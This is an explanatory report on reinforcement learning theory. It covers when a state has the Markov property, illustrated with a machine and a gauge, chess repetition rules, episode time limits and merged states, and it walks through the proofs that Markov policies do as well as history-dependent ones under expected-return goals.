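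In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) created the problem in the video game Pong. An expert program that sees the whole screen plays the game, while a learner watches a recording in which the opponent's position and the score are masked. The expert tends to hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner and cannot return it, so centre shots look better to the learner than they are. The researchers trained two versions of DQN, a form of Q-learning that stores its estimates in a neural network, on the masked recordings. One version had a memory of earlier frames. Neither learned to play well, and learning from the recordings worked worse than learning by playing the masked game directly.

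Their remedy is to assume the worst about whatever the log cannot show. The mechanic ran the machine at five-sixths of the steps, and none of those runs ended in a stoppage. At the remaining sixth the mechanic serviced it, so the log contains no evidence about what a run would have done. The chance of a stoppage after a forced run therefore lies between 0 and 1/6, and the true figure is 1/12. Their algorithm plans with the pessimistic end of such ranges, and it outperformed the usual versions of DQN across twelve Atari games with masked recordings.

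These limits are wide, and they narrow only if the recorded actions cover nearly every case or someone records the missing variable. The assumption that no variable is missing often goes unstated. According to *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026), people who pre-train a controller on recorded data generally assume that whoever produced the data had the same sensors as the learner.

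### What the property does not mean

The Markov property can hold when outcomes are random, as it does for the state of the machine with a gauge. It can also fail in a deterministic world, because a state that leaves out part of a perfectly predictable mechanism can make the future look random.

Under the Markov property, successive steps can still depend on one another. If the operator always runs the machine, a good machine has no chance of stopping at the next step and a worn one has a chance of 0.5, so the readings are strongly related. Older readings also help predict tomorrow's when today's is unknown. The chance that tomorrow's reading is "stopped" is 0.1 if the machine was good yesterday and 0.25 if it was worn. The second figure is only 0.25 because a worn machine may stop today, in which case it is repaired and back in good condition tomorrow. Once today's reading is known, yesterday's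 does not change the probabilities for tomorrow.

The Markov property allows the past to influence the future, but only through the current state. The machine may be in good condition today because someone serviced it yesterday. Once an operator reads "good" on the gauge, knowing about the service would not help predict the machine's future condition.

Unchanging dynamics are a further assumption, separate from the Markov property. Szepesvári's definition combines the two by using one function p for all time steps, as the equality above does. The Markov property can still hold when worn machines stop more often in summer, as in the earlier example, if the operator knows the date. An operator who does not know the date needs the log, because a recent series of stoppages is evidence that it is summer.

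Machado explains in the lecture slides *CMPUT 365 Introduction to RL* that a Markov state also need not contain everything worth knowing, as long as it "has not forgotten" anything worth knowing. In blackjack, the state can leave out the next card, which the player has not seen. But if the dealer does not reshuffle between hands, a state that leaves out the cards already played is missing evidence about the next card that the player once had. In poker, the state leaves out the other players' hidden cards but includes their past bets and the player's memory of who likes to bluff.

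Whether a task is Markov therefore depends on how its state is defined. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats the property as a restriction on the state rather than on the decision process. In every environment, the complete history is a Markov state, because conditioning on the state is then the same as conditioning on the history. That state is usually too large to be useful, so the practical question is whether the designer can choose a smaller one that is also Markov, which depends on the environment.

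### Position without velocity

A puck slides along a frictionless track at one metre per step, and the state is its position. The puck is now at 10 metres. If it was at 9 one step ago, it will be at 11 next, and if it was at 11, it will be at 9. The next position depends on the previous position as well as the current one, so position alone is not a Markov state. Someone who sees only the current position can do no better than guess between 9 and 11, even though the puck's motion is not random.

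Adding the velocity makes the state Markov, and so does adding the previous position, an approach covered in a later section. But position and velocity are not enough if the agent can push the puck and the motor responds one step late. A puck at 10 metres moving right will speed up if the agent pushed it on the previous step and will not if the agent did nothing, so the state must also include the pending push. Real equipment has many such lingering effects, including slow sensors, bending parts and bearings that warm up, so a physical state is usually Markov only to a good approximation.

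### Chess

A Markov state must determine which actions are available, and the arrangement of pieces on a chessboard does not. If a player moves the king one square and back while the opponent moves a knight out and back, the pieces stand exactly where they did before. But the player can no longer castle, because the International Chess Federation's *Laws of Chess* (FIDE, 2026) forbid castling once the king has moved.

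FIDE's *Article 9*, on drawn games, defines a position more fully. Two positions are the same only if the same player is to move, the same kinds of pieces stand on the same squares, and all the possible moves are the same. This covers castling and the en passant capture, which is possible only immediately after a pawn has advanced two squares. Even so, the position is not a Markov state, because the game ends automatically in a draw when a position has appeared five times, or after 75 moves by each player without a capture or a pawn move. The same move in the same position can therefore end the game or let it continue, depending on earlier moves.

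Adding a count of how often the current position has appeared is not enough to make the state Markov. The next step depends on how often the position after the move has appeared, so the state needs a record of every position since the last capture or pawn move. It can leave out earlier positions because they cannot recur.

Chess programs approximate this record. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network receives the last eight board positions with a repetition count for each, the castling rights and the number of moves without progress. A move can recreate a position from twenty moves ago, outside this window, so the network's input is not strictly Markov. The program also searches ahead using the exact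 rules, including those that end the game, so it does not depend on the network alone to detect a draw.

The rules chosen for the environment also determine how much the state must include. Under AlphaZero's rules, the third repetition of a position is an automatic draw, whereas under FIDE's rules a player has to claim it. The network in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) receives a count of moves by either player since the last capture or pawn move, capped at 100. This count is sufficient if the game ends at 100. Under FIDE's rules the game need not end until 150, and the capped count cannot distinguish the positions in between.

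From one player's point of view, the opponent's reply is part of the environment, so even a complete record of the position is Markov only if the reply does not depend on anything else, such as the opponent's fatigue.

### An episode with a time limit and no clock

Many training environments stop after a fixed number of steps, T, and start again. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that if the task really ends at step T, the state should include the time left. Otherwise, the same state and action lead to another ordinary state early in the episode but end the episode on the last step. An agent could count the steps from its history, but a policy that uses only the current state cannot.

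Pardo and colleagues' smallest example has two states. In state A the agent can stay, for no reward, or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave B, where it receives −1 at every step. With three steps, jumping at once gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and staying twice and then jumping gives 1. An agent that knows the time can get 1, while one that sees only "A" must follow the same rule at every step. Pardo and colleagues conclude that the second agent does best by staying in A, for a total of 0. This is correct for three steps or more, but with two steps, an agent that jumps with probability 0.5 each time has an expected return of 0.25.

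The time limit also makes the apparent probability that an episode ends in a given state depend on the policy. If an agent stays in the starting state for the whole episode, one of every T steps there ends the episode, so the probability appears to be 1/T. If the agent leaves immediately and never returns, the probability appears to be 0. Neither value describes the environment, which ends the episode at a fixed time.

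If the state includes the time left, the task becomes T copies of the original MDP, one for each step, and every action leads to the next copy. If the limit exists only for convenience in training and the real task continues, the time left does not belong in the state, and the learning algorithm has to treat the interruption differently from a true end of the task.

### Merged states

Designers often merge states to make a problem smaller, but merging can destroy the Markov property. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, give a deterministic example with five states. From state 1, action a leads to state 2a and action b leads to state 2b. Action a then leads from 2a to state 3 with no reward, and from 2b to state 4 with a reward of 1. If a designer merges 2a and 2b, the probability that action a leads from the merged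 state to state 3 is 1 if the previous action was a and 0 if it was b.

A designer can give each original state a weight, such as its share of visits, and compute average transition probabilities for the merged state. The result satisfies the Markov property by construction, but it is a different process from the original. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a deterministic MDP of four states, two of them merged. Averaging gives one transition a probability of 0.5, although it is certain given the previous state and action. The correct weights also change with the policy, as the machine's stoppage rate does. No fixed amount of memory is sufficient in the paper's example, because the agent can repeat an action any number of times before the difference between the merged states shows.

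Merging states sometimes preserves the Markov property. Suppose the machine's wear affects either the left bearing or the right one, with equal probability, and the gauge reads "worn" in both cases. If either kind of wear stops the machine with probability 0.5 on each run, the reading is still enough to predict stoppages. Now suppose left wear stops it with probability 0.3 and right wear with probability 0.7. When the gauge first changes to "worn", the chance of a stoppage on the next run is still 0.5. If the machine survives that run, the probability that the left bearing is the worn one rises to 0.7, and the chance of a stoppage on the following run drops to 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The gauge reading that made the machine an MDP would then no longer have the Markov property, because the chance of a stoppage depends on earlier runs as well as the current reading.

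A gauge that always showed the same reading would merge everything into a single state, and its next reading would be perfectly predictable. Allen and colleagues warn that a program trained only to predict its own next state can settle on such a useless summary. Rewards often reveal the problem, but not for this machine, because a run always earns 10, a service 0 and a repair −50. The one-reading gauge satisfies the equality at the start of this section, but it fails because a Markov state must also determine which actions are available, and those are different when the machine has stopped. If the operator could press "run" on a stopped machine and earn nothing, the rewards would reveal the problem too, since a run straight after a service would earn 10 and a run straight after a failed run would earn 0.

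## Why a Markov state makes the history unnecessary

The complete history is a Markov state in every environment, but it grows too large to use. A smaller Markov state, such as the machine's gauge reading, is a good substitute only if an agent that acts on it alone can get as much reward as one that also keeps the log. A theorem guarantees this for MDPs with finitely many states and actions when the planner knows the dynamics function. The goal must be to maximize the expected sum of rewards, either over a fixed number of steps or discounted over infinitely many steps. Under these conditions, for every policy that uses the history, there is a Markov policy whose expected return is at least as high.

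The best Markov policy cannot beat the best policy overall, because Markov policies are among the policies that may use the history. Showing that it does equally well takes a proof. The Markov property implies that the log does not improve the operator's forecast of what a run will do, but the theorem is about choices, and the log might still seem useful for carrying out a plan that spans several steps. Mahajan, in *Structural results for MDP*, admits that the theorem looks like a "tall claim", since the rival policies can analyse the past in the most sophisticated way imaginable. His proof applies one elementary inequality repeatedly.

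### Information that cannot help

The statistician David Blackwell posed the underlying question in a 1964 paper (abstract reprinted in Celebratio Mathematica). Someone observes x and y, chooses an action a, and receives an income u(y, a), which does not depend on x. Is there any point in letting the choice depend on x?

Suppose the factory closes after one more step. The operator knows the gauge reading, y, and the name of the person who worked the previous shift, x. For each reading, let f(y) be an action with the highest income. Any other rule, g(x, y), may use the name as well, but for every name and every reading

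u(y, f(y)) ≥ u(y, g(x, y)),

because no action earns more than the best one for that reading. An inequality that holds in every case also holds on average, so the operator loses nothing by ignoring the name.

The argument does not depend on the probabilities of x and y. If one colleague is careless, the name may be excellent evidence about the machine's condition, but it adds nothing once the operator has read the gauge. Randomising does not help either, because a coin toss that does not affect the income can count as part of x, and ignoring it does not reduce the income.

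Blackwell's abstract adds that in one formal version of the question, x sometimes does help. This can happen when there are infinitely many actions. Suppose the action a is any whole number from 1 upwards and the income is 1 − 1/a, so a larger number always earns more and no number is best. Let x also be a whole number from 1 upwards, and consider the rule "choose x + 1". No fixed choice does at least as well as this rule for every x. But if x comes from a known probability distribution, the rule's average income is below 1, and a large enough fixed choice earns at least as much. Blackwell proved that when the distribution is known, letting the action depend on x never helps. With finitely many actions, a best one always exists, so the problem does not arise.

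### Working back from the last step

Blackwell's principle covers a single decision whose income depends only on y. To use it in an MDP, let y be the current state and x the rest of the history. The proof must show that, at each step, everything the current choice can still affect depends only on the state and the action.

At the last step, only one reward remains. Let h be a history that ends in state s. By the Markov property, the expected reward after action a is r(s, a), whatever else h contains. This is an income of the form u(y, a), so the agent can choose the last action from the state alone. The best expected reward is

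f₁(s) = maxₐ r(s, a).

One step earlier, the choice affects two things: the reward that follows, and the state in which the last step begins. Suppose the agent will use the best rule at the last step, so that arriving there in state s' is worth f₁(s'). The expected total, given the history and the action, is then

r(s, a) + γ Σₛ' p(s' | s, a) f₁(s').

The Markov property enters this formula twice. It replaces the expected reward given h and a with r(s, a), and it replaces the probability of s' given h and a with p(s' | s, a). The result contains no trace of the history beyond s, so Blackwell's principle applies again and the agent can choose this action from the state too. The same argument works for the step before, and for every earlier one. With N steps left, the best expected total is

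f_N(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ' p(s' | s, a) f_{N−1}(s') ],

which is Bellman's equation of 1957 with a discount factor added. A policy that chooses a maximising action at each step is Markov and deterministic, and no policy earns more.

The order of the replacements matters, so the proof starts with the last step. The new rule for that step is best in every state, so it remains best when the proof replaces the earlier rules, even if that changes how often the process reaches each state.

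The machine example illustrates the replacements. Suppose the factory closes after three steps, γ is 0.9, and the machine starts good. A gauge now shows the machine's condition, but the operator still services it after every two runs in a row, as before the gauge was installed. The operator runs the machine twice and then services it, or repairs it if it has stopped. After two runs it is good with probability 0.64, worn with probability 0.26 and stopped with probability 0.1. The expected return is 10 + 9 − 0.81 × 0.1 × 50 = 14.95.

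If the operator runs a working machine at the last step instead of servicing it, the expected return rises to 22.24. If the operator also changes the rule for the second step, still running a good machine but servicing a worn one, it rises to 25.3. The rule for the first step is already the best one. The table gives the expected total for each choice, assuming the best choices afterwards.

| Steps left | Run, good | Service, good | Run, worn | Service, worn | Repair, stopped |
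|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | −50 |
| 2 | 19 | 9 | −8 | 9 | −41 |
| 3 | 25.3 | 17.1 | −4.4 | 17.1 | −32.9 |

Each row depends only on the row above it. For example, the best totals in the second row are 19 for a good machine and 9 for a worn one, so running a good machine with three steps left is worth 10 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 19 + 0.2 × 9) = 25.3. This kind of calculation is called dynamic programming. Bellman's *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954) introduced the theory for making decisions in many stages about a system described by a set of "state variables".

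Without the gauge, the proof fails because income depends on x as well as y, and Blackwell's principle requires it to depend only on y. At the last step, the log is useless to an operator who sees only "working", because a run brings in 10 whether the machine is good or worn. With two steps left, the log matters. If the chance that the next run stops the machine is c, running is worth 10 + 0.9 × [10 × (1 − c) − 50 × c] = 19 − 54c, and servicing is worth 9. After four uneventful runs since the last service, c is about 0.181 and running is worth about 9.3. After five, c is about 0.188 and running is worth about 8.8, so the best action changes from running to servicing while the observation stays the same.

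Mahajan's argument adapts one that Hans Witsenhausen published in 1979 about real-time coding of messages. The standard textbook proof establishes the theorem together with Bellman's equation. Mahajan's proof works without the equation and uses only the fact that, for a fixed action, the expected future cost is the same given the current state as it is given everything observed. It therefore also covers some summaries of the history that are not ordinarily called states, which a later section discusses. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves a similar result for a wider class of goals.

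### When there is no last step

The rule that backward induction finds may depend on the time left, as it does for a worn machine. The textbook chapter *Markov Decision Problems* has a simpler example. In the first of two states, the agent can stay for a reward of 5 or move to the second state for a reward of 10. Every later step in the second state gives a reward of 2. Over T steps, the best plan is to stay until the last step and then move, for an average reward of 5 + 5/T per step. No policy that ignores the time left can match this average.

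If the process never ends, there is no last step to wait for. With a discount factor γ, waiting forever is worth 5 / (1 − γ) and cashing in at once is worth 10 + 2γ / (1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, waiting is worth 50 and cashing in is worth 28, so the agent should never cash in. Waiting is better whenever γ is above 5/8. The future looks the same from every step that begins in the first state, so the best choice there is the same at every step.

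Backward induction cannot start without a last step, but the equation it uses has a version that refers to no step at all. If v(s) is the best expected discounted return from state s, it should satisfy

v(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ' p(s' | s, a) v(s') ].

This is the Bellman optimality equation. It gives one equation for each state, with the unknown values on both sides. The proof has to show that the equations have exactly one solution, that no policy earns more than this solution, and that some stationary policy earns as much.

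#### One solution

The right-hand side acts as a procedure that takes a list of guessed values, one per state, and returns a new list. If two lists differ by at most d in every entry, the new lists differ by at most γd. For each state and action, the sum averages the guesses over the next states. Averaging cannot increase the largest difference, and multiplying by γ shrinks it, so the two totals in brackets differ by at most γd. Taking the maximum over actions cannot widen that gap.

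Mathematicians call such a procedure a contraction. If two lists solved the equations, the procedure would leave both unchanged, so the largest difference d between them would satisfy d ≤ γd. Since γ is below 1, d must be 0, and the lists are the same.

A solution also exists. If we start with any list and apply the procedure repeatedly, each round changes the list by at most γ times as much as the previous round did, so the lists converge to a limit, which the procedure leaves unchanged. This is a case of Banach's fixed-point theorem, and the repeated calculation is called value iteration. When it starts from zeros, its first three rounds give the best totals in the three rows of the table above.

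The argument fails when γ = 1. Adding 1 to every value then adds 1 to both sides of every equation, so no solution could be unique. The machine's equations then have no solution, because its income has no upper limit.

#### No policy earns more

The second point follows from applying the finite theorem to a process that lasts N steps and then gives a final reward of v(s′), where s′ is the final state. Backward induction starts from v instead of zeros, and by the Bellman equation each round returns v unchanged. So no policy, even one that uses the history, has an expected return above v(s) when this process starts in state s.

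The endless process differs only in what follows step N. For the machine, the income from then on is worth at most 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100 at that time, and the smallest of the three values of v, calculated below, is about 26.3. A policy's value in the endless process can therefore exceed v(s) by at most 0.9ᴺ × 73.7, which is about 0.002 for N = 100. This bound holds for every N and shrinks towards 0 as N grows, so no policy's value can exceed v(s).

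#### A stationary policy earns as much

In each state, choose an action that attains the maximum in the Bellman equation, and use this choice at every step. The result is a deterministic stationary policy, which textbooks call greedy with respect to v. Let w(s) be its expected return from state s. If the policy takes action a in state s, then

w(s) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ' p(s' | s, a) w(s').

The optimal values v satisfy the same equations, because a attains the maximum. The same contraction argument, without the choice of action, shows that these equations have only one solution, so w equals v. One stationary policy is therefore best from every starting state.

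When the action set is finite, some action attains the maximum. RL Theory's lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* give an example in which none does, with reward 1 − 1/a, the same income that caused a problem for Blackwell's principle. An agent can get arbitrarily close to 1 but cannot reach it. Blackwell later proved that whenever an optimal policy exists, a stationary optimal policy also exists, according to the abstract of his 1970 paper *On Stationary Policies*.

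This line of work began with the finite discounted problem. In *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, Blackwell (1962) credits Howard with solving it and describes the undiscounted version as substantially harder. In the survey *Total Reward Criteria*, Feinberg credits Blackwell and Krylov with proving that MDPs with finitely many states and actions have stationary optimal policies. Feinberg also explains that discounting is convenient because the contraction holds automatically when rewards are bounded and the discount factor is below 1, whereas undiscounted models with infinitely many states need separate treatment and sometimes give different answers, as the next section describes.

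Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, describe the existence of an optimal stationary policy as the basis of existing reinforcement learning algorithms. Q-learning, for example, keeps a table with one number for each state and action, and doesn't store the history or the time. This table can represent an optimal policy only because, by the theorem, there is one that depends on the current state alone.

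### The machine solved

For the machine with a gauge, the three Bellman equations are

v(good) = max { 10 + 0.9 × [0.8 v(good) + 0.2 v(worn)], 0.9 v(good) },

v(worn) = max { 10 + 0.9 × [0.5 v(worn) + 0.5 v(stopped)], 0.9 v(good) },

v(stopped) = −50 + 0.9 v(good).

The first entry in each maximum is the value of running the machine, and the second is the value of servicing it. The maximums make the equations awkward to solve directly, but we can guess which entry in each is larger, solve the simpler equations that result, and check that the solution agrees with the guess. If it does, it is also the only solution to the original equations.

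Guess that the operator should run a good machine and service a worn one. Then v(worn) = 0.9 v(good), and the first equation becomes

v(good) = 10 + 0.72 v(good) + 0.162 v(good),

so 0.118 v(good) = 10 and v(good) is about 84.7. It follows that v(worn) is about 76.3 and v(stopped) is about 26.3.

The check compares each choice with its alternative.

| Condition | Value of running | Value of servicing | Value of repairing | Best action |
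|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 84.7 | 76.3 | not available | run |
| worn | 56.1 | 76.3 | not available | service |
| stopped | not available | not available | 26.3 | repair |

The guess was right. Running a worn machine once, and acting as well as possible afterwards, gives an expected return of 56.1, about 20 less than servicing it. The 56.1 is the sum of 10 for the run, 0.9 × 0.5 × 76.3 for the case where the machine survives, and 0.9 × 0.5 × 26.3 for the case where it stops. An operator who always runs the machine repeats this mistake, and so has an expected return of only about 40.1 from a good start.

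A worn machine is worth about 8.5 less than a good one, which is a smaller loss than the mistake causes. That 8.5 is the value lost by waiting one step while someone services the machine. Servicing has the same value in both working conditions, because it leads to a good machine from either.

The answer depends only slightly on how much the operator values future income. Solving the same equations with γ left as an unknown shows that servicing a worn machine is better whenever γ is above about 0.29. Running a worn machine makes sense only if the operator values next month's income at less than about 29% of this month's.

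Value iteration reaches the same answer without a guess. If all values start at zero, the largest error is 84.7, and each round multiplies the bound on the error by 0.9, so 43 rounds are enough to bring every value within 1 of its true value. The best actions appear after a single round, which gives the values 10, 10 and −50. An operator who uses these as the values of the next states runs a good machine and services a worn one.

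### Matching any policy one step at a time

The theorem can also be proved without looking for the best policy, by taking an arbitrary policy and constructing a Markov policy with the same expected return. Derman and Strauch (1966) published this construction in *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes*. Their "memoryless rules" may depend on the time step as well as the state, so they are what this report calls Markov policies.

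Fix a starting state and any policy, however elaborate its use of the log. Suppose that at step t, when the machine is worn, this policy services it in 70% of cases, counting together all the histories that lead there. The Markov policy services a worn machine at step t with probability 0.7, without asking which history occurred. In general, it takes action a in state s at step t with probability

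P(Aₜ = a | Sₜ = s),

calculated under the original policy. If the original policy never reaches s at step t, the choice there does not matter.

The claim is that for every step, state and action, the probability of being in that state and taking that action is the same under both policies. Derman and Strauch prove it by induction. At step 0, both policies start in the same state and choose actions with the same probabilities. Now suppose that the claim holds at step t. The probability of each state at the next step is

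P(Sₜ₊₁ = s') = Σₛ Σₐ P(Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a) p(s' | s, a).

The Markov property justifies this formula for the original policy. Without it, histories that share the same s and a could lead to s' with different probabilities, and the sum would need a separate term for each history. With the property, every quantity on the right-hand side is the same for both policies, so the probability of each state at step t + 1 is also the same. The Markov policy then chooses actions in each state in the same proportions as the original policy, so the claim holds at step t + 1.

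The expected reward at step t is the sum of P(Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a) r(s, a) over all states and actions. Since these probabilities match, the expected rewards match at every step, and so does the expected return for any discount factor.

#### Single steps match, whole paths do not

Suppose the machine starts in good condition and the operator tosses a coin once, before the first step. Whenever the machine is working, the operator runs it if the coin landed heads and services it if the coin landed tails. This policy depends on the history, because the first action in the log shows how the coin landed and the gauge does not.

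At step 1, the probability is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 that the coin landed heads and the machine is good, 0.1 that it landed heads and the machine is worn, and 0.5 that it landed tails and the machine is good. The matching Markov policy runs the machine with probability 0.5 at step 0. At step 1, it runs a good machine with probability 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5) = 4/9 and always runs a worn one.

Over these two steps, the operator with the coin either runs the machine twice, for a return of 10 + 9 = 19, or services it twice, for a return of 0. Each has probability 0.5, so the expected return is 9.5. The Markov policy's second choice does not depend on its first, so it can run the machine in one step and service it in the other.

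| Actions | Return | Probability, coin at the start | Probability, Markov policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| run, run | 19 | 0.5 | 0.278 |
| run, service | 10 | 0 | 0.222 |
| service, run | 9 | 0 | 0.222 |
| service, service | 0 | 0.5 | 0.278 |

The expected return is 9.5 in both cases, but the Markov policy has a return of 0 much less often. Two policies can give the same probabilities of states and actions at each step and still give different probabilities of whole paths. This is why the theorem specifies an expected sum of rewards as the goal. An operator with a different goal, such as avoiding a return of 0, would prefer the Markov policy.

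The matching policy also depends on the starting state. If the machine starts worn, it can be good at step 1 only after tails, so the matching policy always services a good machine at that step instead of running it with probability 4/9. RL Theory notes that some history-dependent policies have no single matching policy that works from every starting state. The theorem still holds because, from any given start, the matching policy earns what the original policy earned, and the greedy stationary policy earns at least as much from every start.

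#### A stationary match

With discounting, even a stationary policy can match the expected return. Let m(s, a) be the discounted number of times a policy takes action a in state s:

m(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a).

Researchers call m the occupancy measure. The expected return is the sum of m(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions, so two policies with the same m have the same return. The original policy has the same occupancy measure as the stationary policy that takes action a in state s with probability m(s, a) divided by the sum of m(s, b) over all available actions b.

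For the operator with the coin, m is about 3.39 for running a good machine and 5 for servicing one. The matching stationary policy runs a good machine with probability 3.39 / 8.39, or about 0.40, and always runs a worn one. From a good start, its expected return is about 20.0, the same as the operator's and halfway between the 40.1 of always running and the 0 of always servicing.

This works, again, because the environment responds only to the current state and action. The discounted number of visits to a state s' equals the probability of starting there, plus γ times the sum of m(s, a) p(s' | s, a) over all states and actions. The matching stationary policy's visits satisfy the same equations, which have only one solution. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) extends the equivalence to collections of history-dependent policies. This helps with proofs about learning from recorded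 data, which often assume that a Markov policy collected the data.

RL Theory uses this match to complete its own proof of the theorem. It first uses the Bellman equation to show that a greedy policy is the best among stationary policies, then uses occupancy measures to show that no history-dependent policy does better.

Derman and Strauch instead wanted to treat problems in which the goal depends on the long-run share of time spent on each state and action, possibly with constraints on those shares. Stationary policies can do worse than other policies in such problems, but the step-by-step match shows that Markov policies do not. The matching policy may have to choose actions at random, but Feinberg proved that Markov policies without randomisation do as well as any others when the starting state is fixed and the goal is the expected total reward.

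### How much the theorem saves

*Markov Decision Problems* shows that the number of deterministic stationary policies is the product of the numbers of actions available in each state. The machine has two actions when it is good, two when it is worn and one when it has stopped, so it has 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 such policies. An operator could work out the return of each by hand.

Policies that use the log are far more numerous, even with the gauge. Over ten steps from a good start, the machine can produce 15,556 histories after which the operator can choose between running and servicing. This gives 2¹⁵⁵⁵⁶ deterministic policies, a number with 4,683 digits.

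That count includes many duplicates. A policy that runs the machine at the first step also specifies what the operator would do after servicing it at that step, which never happens. *Markov Decision Problems* calls this irrelevant information and keeps it only to simplify the definition. If we treat policies that differ only in such instructions as the same, about 4 × 10⁷⁸ remain over ten steps. Either way, the count grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

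| Steps | Distinct plans that may use the log | Deterministic stationary policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 30 | 4 |
| 5 | 51,750 | 4 |
| 10 | about 4 × 10⁷⁸ | 4 |

In the first row, there are more stationary policies than plans only because each policy also includes an action for a worn machine, which cannot occur at the first step. An operator whose choices can also depend on the time step has two possible actions at the first step and four possible rules at each later step, which makes 2 × 4⁹, or 524,288, Markov policies over ten steps. Backward induction finds the best of them by calculating at most five numbers per step, one for each pair of a state and an available action.

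The storage needed for a policy shrinks in the same way. Puterman and Chan point out that history-dependent policies generally need too much memory to be usable over a long horizon. A stationary policy for the machine is a list of three actions.

The theorem alone does not make large problems easy, because the number of stationary policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With 100 states and two actions in each, there are 2¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 10³⁰, too many to compare one by one. Value iteration instead works with the values of states, and each round takes only about 20,000 multiplications.

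## When history matters even with a Markov state

The theorem shows that an agent that observes a Markov state can ignore earlier history and still act optimally, provided that its goal is to maximize the expected sum of rewards, each reward depends on nothing earlier than the current state and action, and the agent knows the dynamics function. If any of these conditions fails, history may improve the agent's decisions. The usual remedy is to add to the state whatever part of the history the new problem requires.

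### A target instead of an average

A coin toss pays 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a sure 1 and a gamble that pays 2 or 0, also with equal probability, and the game ends. The agent's only goal is for the total to reach 2. The state after the toss is the same whether the coin paid 0 or 1, because the same two choices follow with the same payoffs.

| Coin paid | Chance of reaching 2 with the sure 1 | Chance of reaching 2 with the gamble |
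|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

An agent that ignores the coin succeeds with probability 0.5 whichever choice it makes, and picking at random doesn't help. An agent that remembers the coin can gamble after a 0 and take the sure 1 after a 1. It succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75.

Memory is useful here because of the goal. Both choices give an expected total of 1.5, so an agent maximising the expected total would gain nothing by remembering. Blackwell's principle does not apply, because it requires the income from the last choice to depend only on the state and action, and success here also depends on what the agent has already won. A memoryless policy that matches the original's probabilities at each step does not solve the problem either, because the probabilities of whole paths can still differ.

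The machine gives a similar result. Suppose the factory closes after five steps, the machine starts good, and the owner pays a prize if the total income reaches 40. After three steps the gauge reads "worn". An operator who has earned 30 should service the machine and then run it, which reaches 40 for certain. An operator who has earned only 20, because of an earlier service, needs 10 from each remaining step and should run the worn machine twice, which succeeds with probability 0.5. The gauge and the clock read the same in both cases. The rule with the highest expected income always services a worn machine with two steps left and wins the prize with probability 0.96, while the rule that also uses past income wins it with probability 0.98.

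Adding the running total to the state solves this problem. In the coin game, the agent then chooses in one of two states, "won 0" or "won 1". If we also replace the payoffs with a single reward of 1 for finishing with at least 2, the expected return equals the probability of success. This gives an ordinary MDP with a Markov policy that succeeds with probability 0.75.

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, develop this remedy for many goals, including hitting a target as closely as possible and limiting the worst outcomes. They call the running total the agent's "stock". With discounting, the stock after each step is

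cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ + rₜ₊₁) / γ.

Dividing by γ expresses past rewards in the units of future ones. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 now counts as about 11.1 at the next step, because later rewards are discounted more. The stock can also begin at minus the target, so the aim is always to finish at zero or above. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained one agent of this kind to play the video game Pong and could make it aim for different final scores by changing the starting stock.

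Adding the stock doesn't solve every problem. Suppose an agent can press a button that gives a reward of 1 and ends the game, or wait and get no reward. There is no last step, γ is below 1, and the goal is a return above 0. Pressing after any finite wait meets the goal, so a planner that looks one step ahead always rates waiting as highly as pressing, but an agent that always waits gets nothing. Ávila Pires and colleagues use this case to show that their planning method can fail for a threshold goal with discounting and no fixed end. With a finite horizon and no discounting, the method works for any goal of the form "maximise the expected value of a function of the total".

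Enlarging the state can also greatly increase the number of states. If all rewards are multiples of 10, the total takes few values, but if rewards can be any real number, nearly every history may have its own total. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, describe the resulting algorithms as much more computationally demanding in practice.

### Goals that need no memory

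Marthe and colleagues ask which goals dynamic programming can optimise exactly without a running total in undiscounted problems with a finite horizon. One necessary condition is that adding the same amount to two options must never reverse the preference between them. The coin game violates this condition because the gamble beats the sure 1 when nothing has been won, but loses to it when 1 has already been won.

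Among goals that vary continuously with the distribution of returns, the only ones that qualify are the expected return and the exponential utilities,

(1/λ) log E[exp(λG)],

where G is the return, E is the expected value and λ is a number other than 0. A negative λ makes the agent avoid risk and a positive one makes it seek risk. At λ = −1, the sure 1 is worth 1 and the gamble about 0.57. If the agent has already won 1, they are worth 2 and about 1.57. Past winnings add the same amount to every option, so the agent can forget them. With discounting, the exponential goal no longer has this property in the same form. A planner can still handle it by changing the function at each step, but the resulting policy depends on the time.

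In *Pure stationary optimal strategies in Markov decision processes*, Gimbert studies which goals always have an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary when the process never ends. With finitely many states and actions, these goals include the discounted sum, total and long-run average of rewards. They also include the highest reward that recurs infinitely often, the lowest such reward, and the parity condition, which computer scientists use to encode logical specifications.

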